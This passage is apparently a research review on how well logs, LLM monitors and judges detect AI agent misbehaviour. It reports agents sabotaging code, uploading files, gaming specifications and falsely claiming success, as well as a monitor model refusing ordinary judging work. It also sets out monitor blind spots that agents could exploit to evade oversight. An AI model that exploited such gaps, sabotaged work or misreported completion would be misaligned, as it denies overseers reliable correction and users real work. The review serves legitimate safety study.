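Similar logs can also lose the same events. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system with three sources of evidence: a telemetry log from the software that sent the requests, another from the servers that received them, and the database contents and sent messages that remained after the run. In the main condition, Theodoro stopped the programs that forwarded both logs for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of the three sources.

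Theodoro estimated the number of missing actions by capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a population from incomplete lists that overlap. Let a be the number of actions that only the end state shows, b the number that only the telemetry shows, and c the number that both show. Then

estimated missing actions = a × b / c

In an invented run with a = 30, b = 110 and c = 170, the three sources contain 310 actions and the formula adds about 19 more. The formula assumes that the end state is as likely to show an action the telemetry lost as one it kept.

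In 277 valid runs, the 95% interval around this estimate contained the true count 269 times. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults; counting them as failures gives 269 of 300.) With the two telemetry logs alone, the interval contained the true count only 10 times. The same outage had removed the same actions from both logs, so their agreement gave almost no information about what both had lost. The end state helped because it did not depend on the forwarding programs.

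### The transcript as a measurement point

An LLM monitor that reads only a transcript is limited by which actions the harness recorded in it. Suppose the transcript contains a share k of all bad actions and the monitor flags a share m of those. Its recall over all bad actions is then k × m. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.9, recall is 45%. A better model can raise m, but even with m = 1, recall would be 50%.

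Counting paths is a poor way to estimate k, because an agent may do most of its work through one path. In another of Theodoro's experiments, agents had a batch tool that runs a script of many operations in a single call. They used it for 85.6% of their 1,283 actions. The harness's trace and the gateway log each recorded a script as one entry containing its text. An LLM monitor could read that text and predict what the script would do, but the entry did not list the operations that ran.

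A harness can also leave out part of what the model wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. These refusals, and refusals for one other reason, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so the transcripts lacked only the model's attempts, but a monitor looking for bad intentions needs those too. Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

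Dai and colleagues found the gaps by keeping a second log outside the harness. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes started and files changed. Fixed code then looked for entries in the outside log that had been left out of the transcript, and for entries in the transcript that had no match in the outside log, which meant they had been invented or changed. With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations that the researchers had planted. The check for invented or changed entries raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records.

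LLM readers without the outside log were far worse at noticing omissions. Two language models judged whether each of 14 records was faithful after a model reply had been removed from it. One called 7 of the 14 unfaithful but also rejected 5 of 13 honest records, and the other called 8 unfaithful but also rejected 11 of 14 honest records. The remaining text read smoothly, so the models had little sign that a reply was missing.

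The outside log needed both the log of model traffic and the process record. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before showing it to the agent's model. The log of model traffic contained the same false result as the transcript, but the process record contained the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

A crash can leave gaps in an agent's transcript even when the agent is honest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that asks a ticket service to create a ticket. The service creates it, but the process running the agent crashes before saving the result. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call or show it without a result. A monitor that reads this transcript could wrongly conclude that no ticket exists.

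*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that one reliable record of a forbidden action is enough to refute a claim that an agent always followed a rule. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the record includes every relevant action. An LLM monitor can therefore have good grounds for flagging a run even when the transcript is incomplete, but a finding of no misbehavior applies only to the actions in the transcript.

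A digital signature on the log protects existing entries but cannot reveal one that the harness never wrote. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails to outside addresses, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao and colleagues classify that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

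## How reliably do LLM monitors detect misbehavior in a transcript?

An LLM monitor can miss misbehavior even when the transcript records it in full. The miss rate depends on the kind of misbehavior, the length of the transcript and the model used as the monitor. In one large test, some monitors missed fewer than 10% of the examples of misbehavior and others missed about 70%. Even so, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes LLM monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally.

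### Detection in short examples

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of labeled examples. Each pair has two responses to the same request, only one of which contains misbehavior, so a monitor cannot do well just by treating certain requests as suspicious. Each monitor read a request and one response, then answered whether the response contained misbehavior.

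| Category | Examples | What the bad response does | How the monitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Helps with a harmful request or contains insecure code | Fewest misses |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Gives a wrong answer because the prompt hinted at it | Many misses, few false alarms |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Uses a loophole to make the task look finished | Moderate on both, with large differences between models |

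Across all categories, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Commercial models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far less misbehavior than most open models. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, since the reasoning version of the small model Qwen3-4B missed much less than the version that answers directly.

Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Yang, Hu and colleagues call this an inherent tension, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, and a few, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both.

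The prompt also affected accuracy. In one version of the test, monitors had to quote a passage as evidence of any misbehavior they reported. This requirement reduced missed safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a monitor that has to find a quotation will usually find something to quote. It helped little with sycophancy, which often can't be shown by a single passage.

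The sycophancy examples are hard for another reason. The researchers kept an example only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. Comparing the two runs is a sound way to show that the hint caused the error, but the monitor reads only the run with the hint. It has to work out the right answer itself and then guess whether the hint or an ordinary mistake led to the wrong one.

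The researchers measured these miss rates mainly on cheap models, because a company that checks every run has to pay for every check. Most of the requests and responses are also short for an agent's transcript, at between tens and several thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Why extra training did not generalize

Yang, Hu and colleagues then tried to improve a weak monitor, the direct-answer version of Qwen3-4B. They collected 153,581 more examples, mostly of misbehavior that is easy to produce in bulk, and trained the monitor on different subsets of them.

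| Training data | Result on similar misbehavior | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misses fell from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms | Missed 86% of specification gaming in code |
| Sycophancy in question answering | Few misses | Few misses in nearly every category, but 64% to 93% false alarms |
| The full collection | Better detection of safety violations | Missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before training |

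The model trained on insecure code probably learned to recognize insecure code and to treat its absence as a sign of good behavior. That does not help with specification gaming, because loopholes vary by task and nobody can list them in advance. The model trained on sycophancy rated nearly everything as suspicious, which lowers the miss rate without improving its understanding of the text. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, so the failure is not limited to one small model. The researchers did not try other training methods, some of which might transfer better.

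Even the monitor with the 0% miss rate could raise mostly false alarms in practice. It flags 3% of good examples, so on the benchmark, where half of the examples are bad, 97% of its flags are correct. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Long transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed et al., 2026) studied how transcript length affects monitors. It started from a banking task in SHADE-Arena, a collection of agent tasks, each with a hidden harmful side task. The agent has to read the user's emails, work out how much the user owes each friend and make the payments. The monitor reads the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

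The researchers lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens, mainly by inserting irrelevant email and file searches, and planted one of four violations in each malicious version:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave.
- The user asks for a payment to whoever holds a certain role, and the agent pays someone else.
- The agent makes three transfers of $3,100 in place of one prohibited transfer of $9,500.
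- The agent takes money from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

The measure of success was the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the malicious runs minus that of their harmless counterparts. In transcripts of more than about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave the harmless runs higher scores than the malicious ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was largest in shorter transcripts and close to zero above 50,000 tokens.

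Yang, Muhamed and colleagues call this paranoia, but the name is slightly misleading. A gap near zero means that the scores have largely stopped separating good runs from bad ones, and moving the alarm threshold cannot fix that. If length added a point to every score, the gap would stay the same and an operator could compensate by raising the threshold a point.

Their remedy divides the work between two model calls. The first receives the whole transcript and a neutral instruction to extract certain facts, such as the recipient and amount of each payment. It writes these facts in a short list called the ledger. The second call receives only the ledger, compares it with the safety rules and gives the score. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most of the violations, even in the longest transcripts.

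When asked to judge the runs with split transfers, Claude Haiku 4.5 often mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering and refused to answer. It refused every time in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the time in longer ones. A refusal leaves the operator with no verdict on the kind of run that needs one. The neutral instruction, which limited the first call to extracting entries from a log, also stopped these refusals.

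Checks on the forbidden budget category improved for all seven Claude models tested, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations. For the split transfers, the ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second call did not flag the pattern as suspicious.

A more serious limit is that the researchers wrote a separate extraction instruction for each violation, specifying which facts the first call should collect. The ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behavior. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the more specific instructions rather than from splitting the task into two steps. An operator who doesn't know what the agent might do wrong cannot write such instructions.

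The padding is also artificial. For three of the four violations, it made up more than half of the longest transcripts. A real run of that length would contain more task-relevant text, which could make the transcript easier or harder to follow.

### Reading less of the transcript

More text can also hurt detection for reasons other than length. In another set of experiments, researchers gave monitors different parts of the same runs and compared how well they detected sabotage. One monitor read only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning, and a third both. In the fourth setup, an extractor model read everything and copied out suspicious passages, and an evaluator then scored the run from those passages and a description of the task.

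The runs came from SHADE-Arena and two collections of programming tasks, one with long machine-learning projects and one with single-step coding problems. Extracting evidence first was the best method in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and task collection that the researchers tried. Giving the monitor the full reasoning and actions was best in the remaining one, SHADE-Arena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor.

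Extraction helped most on the single-step coding problems with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, as the monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best alternative, and 19.9 points more of the subtler kinds. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator brought the improvement to 31.5 points, though the methods it was compared with did not use a larger model. The evaluator reads only a few passages, so the larger model adds little to the cost.

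The researchers read transcripts to find out why the full text was a disadvantage. The agents often discussed the sabotage openly in their reasoning, and sometimes quoted the instruction to carry it out. The monitor concluded that the user must have asked for it, even though it also had the user's actual instructions. An evaluator given a few excerpts alongside the task description was more likely to detect the mismatch.

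Extraction fails if the extractor makes the same mistake. In SHADE-Arena, the extractor fairly often considered the side task harmless, or found an excuse for it, so it left out the most suspicious passages and the evaluator could not recover them.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's monitor, which missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read tool calls alone. In the sabotage experiments, the monitor that read only actions was never the best and was the worst in five of the eight combinations. The type of misbehavior probably explains the difference. A command that deletes a folder or uploads a file looks dangerous by itself, but a sabotaged program can look like an ordinary one with a bug, in which case the best evidence of intent is in the agent's reasoning.

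All the monitors in these experiments are older than the models that companies use in late 2026, and newer monitors may well do better. Anthropic's more recent figure for Claude Code, a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks, is better than most results on AutoMonitor-Bench, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The sabotage experiments also covered only transcripts of up to about 40,000 tokens.

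*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI based this on its tests of new models before release. Detection rates may therefore have fallen since the older experiments.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and recorded reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. More severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

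SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that by then the system had been operating for five months and had checked tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor did find some misbehavior, including attempts to upload files to the public internet.

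These numbers imply that fewer than one run in 10,000 led to a moderate alert, but they don't measure recall or the false-positive rate. OpenAI's main evidence about recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, and others they hadn't reported. This is an easy test to pass, because employees report what they happen to notice, and nobody knows how many cases both they and the monitor missed.

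People who read the whole transcript can still disagree about what the agent was doing. In one case, an automated program sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began writing commands addressed to whoever was asking, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI regarded this as extreme confusion more than a serious attempt to manipulate the user, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. To calculate a miss rate, an operator must first decide which interpretation is correct.

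OpenAI's monitor reviewed runs after the fact, so a quick alert did not necessarily stop a run quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later, closer examination of the system by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, over three weeks in July and August 2026. They had access to OpenAI's code, internal documentation and monitor prompts, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They focused on how much agent activity the monitor covered and whether agents could interfere with it.

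*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. When the exercise began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

METR estimates that the monitor missed roughly a tenth of the Codex traffic it was supposed to read between May and July, because it did not check the steps in which Codex condenses its memory to make room when a run becomes too long. OpenAI's staff had found this fault before the exercise and fixed it during the exercise. The monitor also started its check only when the agent handed control back to the user, so a long run could go unchecked until it ended.

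If bad actions were spread evenly over Codex traffic, a monitor that covered 99.2% of the traffic but left a tenth of that unread could have caught at most about 89% of them, even if it made no mistakes on what it read. For all traffic from the strongest models, the limit was between 75% and 94%, and any skipped events would lower it further.

Agents that try to avoid detection are harder for monitors to catch. Rein judges current models relatively bad at hiding misbehavior, but METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents could in principle have defeated the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not evaluated this claim.

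Less is public about the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring after the fact, along with sandboxes and classifiers that can block actions. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because the safeguards were strong. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

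METR received a version of the report with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the report and did not test the monitors, so their review is an informed opinion and gives no detection rate. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

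### Which failures could measurement repair?

Monitors fail for different reasons, and extra measurements help with some of them much more than with others.

| Cause | Example | What measurement can do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is absent from the text | The monitor skips events in which Codex condenses its memory | Supply the evidence, if an instrument covers the action |
| The evidence is present, but the monitor overlooks it or explains it away | A payment goes to an address with one wrong letter | Pick out the evidence, if code can count or compare it |
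| The monitor is poorly calibrated | A demand for quotations reduces misses but increases false alarms | Provide some of the labels needed to set a better threshold |

An operator can often tell why a monitor missed misbehavior by giving it only the decisive passage. If no such passage exists, the transcript lacked the evidence. If the monitor flags the passage alone but not within the full transcript, it overlooked the evidence, and a ledger or an extractor may help. If it gives the passage a high score that is still below the alarm threshold, the threshold is at least part of the problem.

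The case for direct measurement is clearest when a monitor is missing evidence. When OpenAI's monitor skipped part of a transcript, a kernel log of the agent's machine would have kept recording. The log would have shown files and connections but not the agent's reasoning, so it could have replaced only part of the missing evidence. For sycophancy, the missing evidence is a second run without the hint, which would be a useful comparison but can't be obtained from any measurement of the first run.

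Code can recognize only some of the evidence that LLM monitors overlook. Detecting two of the violations in *Paranoid Monitors* takes little or no language understanding once the payments are in a database. Code can compare each address with the approved one letter by letter and add up the transfers to each recipient, however long the transcript is. But it would need the approved addresses and the transfer limit in a usable form, and in the experiments the user stated such things in ordinary language. Code would be little help with the sabotaged programs, because the monitor had already read the incriminating passage and misidentified who had asked for the sabotage.

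After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during security tests, Anthropic narrowed its 2026 search of transcripts to runs that it believed could have had internet access. It first scanned about 141,000 of these transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident.

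Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It still depended on addresses appearing in the text. A network log from each test machine would have recorded any internet access directly.

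Measurement helps least with errors caused by poor calibration. An operator cannot use a byte count to decide how many false alarms to accept. Measurement can still help indirectly, because the operator needs runs with known outcomes to choose a threshold, and fixed code can label some of them with little effort. For example, the code can use file records to find every run in which the agent edited a test. A person still has to decide which of those edits were cheating, and sycophancy or deceptive reasoning may leave no file or connection record for the code to use.

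## Can an LLM judge tell whether a task was really completed?

An agent can fail without doing anything forbidden, by reporting that it has finished a task when the state of the environment shows it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the airline's database has no record of one. A crash or a refusal would alert someone, but after a false success the customer believes the problem is solved.

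Agents often wrongly report success even after checking their work. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived, with a deadline of 30 seconds. In 56 ordinary runs, agents wrongly reported success 21 times, and in 20 of those they had first looked something up. Of those 20, agents saw nothing at the target in six, took the successful start of the transfer as proof of arrival in five, and read the size of the whole folder instead of the file in four. In the other five, the file arrived after the deadline.

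### Advani's two collections of runs

The larger collection comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent talks to a language model playing the customer and uses tools to change records. When the run ends, fixed code compares the final state with the one the task's author specified. Advani collected 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs failed this check.

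A fixed text search then sorted the failures by their closing message. It counted phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as claims of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. It labeled 616 failures as false successes, 753 as honest failures, and 361 as ambiguous. On a sample of 200, a person agreed with 91.5% of the search's labels but only 83.5% of GPT-5's.

False successes made up 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose recorded reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but 3% for the phone company, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, but 15 cases from one domain are too few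 to tell.

The second collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database field when they finish, so Advani did not need to interpret any text. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. The count excludes two agent designs that never write "fail". The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

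### How the judges did

Advani asked five language models whether the agent had completed its task and how confident they were. The main comparison used about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. Advani tested each model with five prompts, and three of them with a sixth that included the official task specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC with every prompt.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
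|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.576 |
| The transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |
| The full transcript and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests, the tool calls and their outputs | 0.605 |
| The full transcript, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The full transcript and the official task specification | 0.632 |

None of the other four judges scored above 0.573 with any prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

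The result with the specification is the most surprising. The specification lists the actions the agent should take, and the transcript lists the actions it took, so a judge could have found many of the failures by comparing the two. Missing evidence therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, got an even worse result from a smaller judge, Mistral-24B, on the older tau-bench. The judge called 99% of 660 runs failures, and its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.433. Counting the agent's steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, but only 0.585 on the shop tasks alone. Naagarajan and Streif point out that success depends on the final state of the database, and that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a person as an abandoned one.

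On AppWorld, the best of three judges reached an AUROC of only 0.54. This is weak evidence against judges, because every run in the sample had failed. The agent had claimed success in half of the runs and admitted failure in the other half, and Advani measured whether the judges scored the runs with false claims as more likely to have failed. But the judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given every run the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

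### Did confident language mislead the judges?

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave lower failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36, to runs where the agent used completion language than to runs where it admitted failure. But a judge should be more certain of failure when the agent admits it, so this difference alone does not show that the judges made a mistake.

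A small rewriting test gives better evidence. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, without changing the tool calls. Two judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdicts on 11 of the 45 runs whose original messages had explicitly admitted failure. Since only the messages had changed, their wording clearly affected some verdicts.

Confident closing messages explain only part of the problem. Removing the closing message improved four of the five judges by at most 0.076 and made the fifth slightly worse. If these messages were the main cause, the judges should have done much better without them.

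In AppWorld, the judges read only a list of API calls, and Advani suggests that they mistook long, complex sequences for completed work. The evidence for this is weaker, because false successes had more calls than honest failures on the hardest tasks (51 against 34 on average) but fewer on the easiest tasks (23 against 37).

### Errors in the reference

The database check that supplied the labels also makes mistakes. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 official tau2-bench verdicts, and the experts disagreed with 11. Eight of those runs had failed the check although the agent did what the user wanted, and three had passed although it didn't. In one case, the user asked for the total cost of the flights that would remain after two cancellations. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required the reply to contain "1628",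 a total that included the canceled flights.

Such errors matter more for false success than for an overall success rate. If an agent completes a task, reports this truthfully and fails a faulty check, Advani's method labels the run a false success. Wrongly failed runs made up 7% of the experts' sample, and false successes made up 6% of Advani's. The two studies used different agents, so the rates can't be compared directly, but an unknown and possibly large share of the 616 false successes may have been truthful reports. A judge that correctly called those tasks complete would have been marked wrong. However, faulty labels can't easily explain the poor results when judges had the specification, since those judges could also have read the faulty requirements.

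A state check can also read the wrong state without warning. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one such fault in a setup built around tau-bench. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and runs the correct solution to get the expected final state, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's harness then scored each run again, so it compared the correct solution with itself. This gave a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database lowered it to 65.5%.

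### Cheap detectors that are still trained

Advani also trained three small detectors to recognize false claims of success. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and combines the weighted counts with a linear formula. The second applies a set of decision trees to the same counts, and the third is a small neural network. On tau2-bench tasks not used in training, all three had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On AppWorld, the decision trees used the sequence of API calls and reached 0.95 at separating false claims from honest failures, but this does not show whether they could separate false claims from true ones.

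The study then compared the tau2-bench detector based on decision trees with the best judge, supposing that an operator can review 10% of runs.

| Monitor | False successes found | Precision | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 72% | 50% | About 1 ms |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge, without the closing message | 13% | 58% | About 4 s |

These percentages come from samples with very different shares of bad runs. That share equals precision times the flag rate, divided by recall, which gives about 7% for the detector's sample and 45% for the judge's. When 45% of runs are bad, a monitor that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the bad ones, so the judge's 13% recall understates its performance. The high share of bad runs also inflates its precision. If the judge's error rates stayed the same in a sample with 7% bad runs, flagging 10% of runs would find roughly 16% of the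 bad ones, with a precision of about 11%. After this correction, the detector still has higher recall, but the judge no longer has higher precision.

The detector's figures may also overstate how well it works. Its recall at different flag rates implies an AUROC of about 0.9, which suggests that the test included tasks from the training data, so the detector would probably do worse on new tasks.

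These detectors are models trained on labeled runs to recognize words that tend to accompany false success. Their results show that a small model can beat a large one at a narrow task, but not that non-learned measurements beat learned monitors. The non-learned parts of the study are the state check that supplied the labels and the text search for claims. An operator who can run the state check on live tasks doesn't need the detector, because code can flag any run where the agent claims success and the check fails.

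The detector also relies on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the method. The linear version rose back to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, which have to be labeled by hand or with a state check. The detector did poorly on the rewriting test too. All 50 rewritten runs were false successes by definition, but the new closing messages raised only 10 of them above a detector score of 0.5.

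### Newer judges and better evidence

Advani's judges are old by the standards of late 2026. The best of them, Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and GPT-4o from 2024. Current models can judge written answers accurately. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of paired responses to the same request, and found that GPT-5.6 picked the correct response 93.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 94.7% when both models could reason first. But these judges compared two answers rather than reviewing an agent's run, so the result does not show how well they would recognize false success.

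A newer judge that couldn't see the end state made the opposite mistake from Advani's. Orzechowski and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the agent's tool calls and final answer from the file-copying runs and from runs where the agent had to delete a file from every site. They compared its judgments with the results of a program that checked the actual state every three seconds until the deadline.

| Basis for accepting a run | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Completed copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
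|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Sonnet 5 never accepted an unfinished task as complete in these runs, but it accepted only 13 of the 33 completed copies and none of the 40 completed deletions. Some of this was a formatting problem, since 44 of its 56 answers on deletions contained no usable verdict. Withholding acceptance was also partly justified, because a transcript that ends a few seconds after a transfer begins may not show whether the file arrived.

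Checking the state once was nearly perfect for copies but poor for deletions, perhaps because a file's name can disappear before every site has removed its data. A state check on a slow system therefore has to specify both what to check and when.

The judge's design also matters. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents an LLM verifier that agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other and almost never passed a failed run. Two older judges passed at least 45% and at least 22% of failed runs, and giving them the same newer model helped only modestly. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, a judge that read general descriptions of success agreed with code on 76 of 88 calls. Replacing the descriptions with explicit questions, each paired with the matching evidence, raised agreement to 85 calls.

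### OpenComputer: reading an application's state

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge to hard-coded checks. It has 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, spreadsheets, and music and 3D software. Each application has a verifier, a Python program that runs on the agent's virtual desktop after the agent stops.

The verifier does not look at the screen. It gets the application's state from whichever source is most reliable:

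- Browsers have a debugging interface that lists open pages and their contents.
- LibreOffice has a programming interface that returns the contents of a given cell.
- Many programs keep their settings and history in small database files, which the verifier can query.
- For other programs, the verifier opens the saved file and reads its structure.

A task's checks then compare the returned values with the required ones. In one Blender task, the agent must build a simple figure, and the checks include whether the saved file contains an object called Head attached to one called Torso. The average task has about seven checks. Before the checks run, the harness tries to save the agent's work, because unsaved changes would be missing from the file.

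Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed runs. The verifier agreed with the human verdict on 113 of them, and the LLM judge agreed on 95. In a representative error, the agent typed "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell when the task required the two words in adjacent cells. The difference is hard to see in a screenshot but obvious from the cell contents.

The judge saw the agent's reasoning, actions and selected screenshots. It could request more screenshots but not the cell contents, so the comparison tests two kinds of evidence as well as two ways of reaching a verdict. A judge with the right evidence might have come much closer. In the voice-agent test, two LLM verifiers that read the tool results agreed with code on 96 of 97 checks of what the agent had changed.

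The choice of tasks also favored the verifier. Wei and colleagues selected tasks whose outcomes code could inspect, and they left out 17 tasks with at least one requirement that code couldn't check reliably. For example, code can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. The 94% agreement applies only to tasks that code can check, and the study does not show how common these are in ordinary office work.

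The verifiers were also repaired before the comparison. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and had both the verifiers and an LLM judge evaluate the runs. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was at fault in 76 of these, and an automated process repaired 68 of the 76. The repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with people on the 120 comparison runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 79%, so without the repairs the verifiers' lead would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 15. With only 120 runs, a 6-point lead could be due to chance.

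One of the repaired faults was in a verifier for the photo program darktable. The verifier looked for the list of tags in one database file, but darktable stored it in another. The agent had met all ten requirements, but the verifier rejected four of them. The LLM evaluator judged all ten correctly, which is how the repair process found the fault. Hard-coded checks were the better final graders here, partly because a language model had helped debug them.

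### When nobody has written down the correct end state

A benchmark can check the final state because its author has specified what that state should be. A company's agent usually has only the user's request, and there may be several acceptable ways to fulfill it. Operators can still check the final state in some of these cases.

Routine tasks are the easiest to verify. In the system that Orzechowski and colleagues built, the operator fills in a template before the agent starts, giving the file, the target site, the expected size in bytes and the deadline. A separate program then checks the state and accepts the agent's report of success only if the state matches the template. Otherwise, the system sends the agent back or waits and checks again. This process accepted 109 of 112 copying runs, many only after a second attempt, and later checks contradicted none of them. It raised costs by 5%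 to 17% for the two models with recorded costs. But the guarantee covers only what the template specifies, so a file of the right size could still have the wrong contents.

For less predictable tasks, an operator can check each action without knowing the correct outcome of the whole task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each tool a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown depending on whether the tool's intended effect has occurred. After a refund call, for example, the check would look for a refund of that amount in the database. An operator could check the agent's closing message the same way, by looking up every refund or booking the agent mentions.

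These checks test whether a reported action happened, which is easier than testing whether it was the right action. They would catch the missing $686 refund, but they would miss a refund that the agent issued to the wrong customer. They would also miss a run in which the agent completed only one of two requests and reported only that one. Even a check of the complete end state would pass a run that reached the correct result through a forbidden step.

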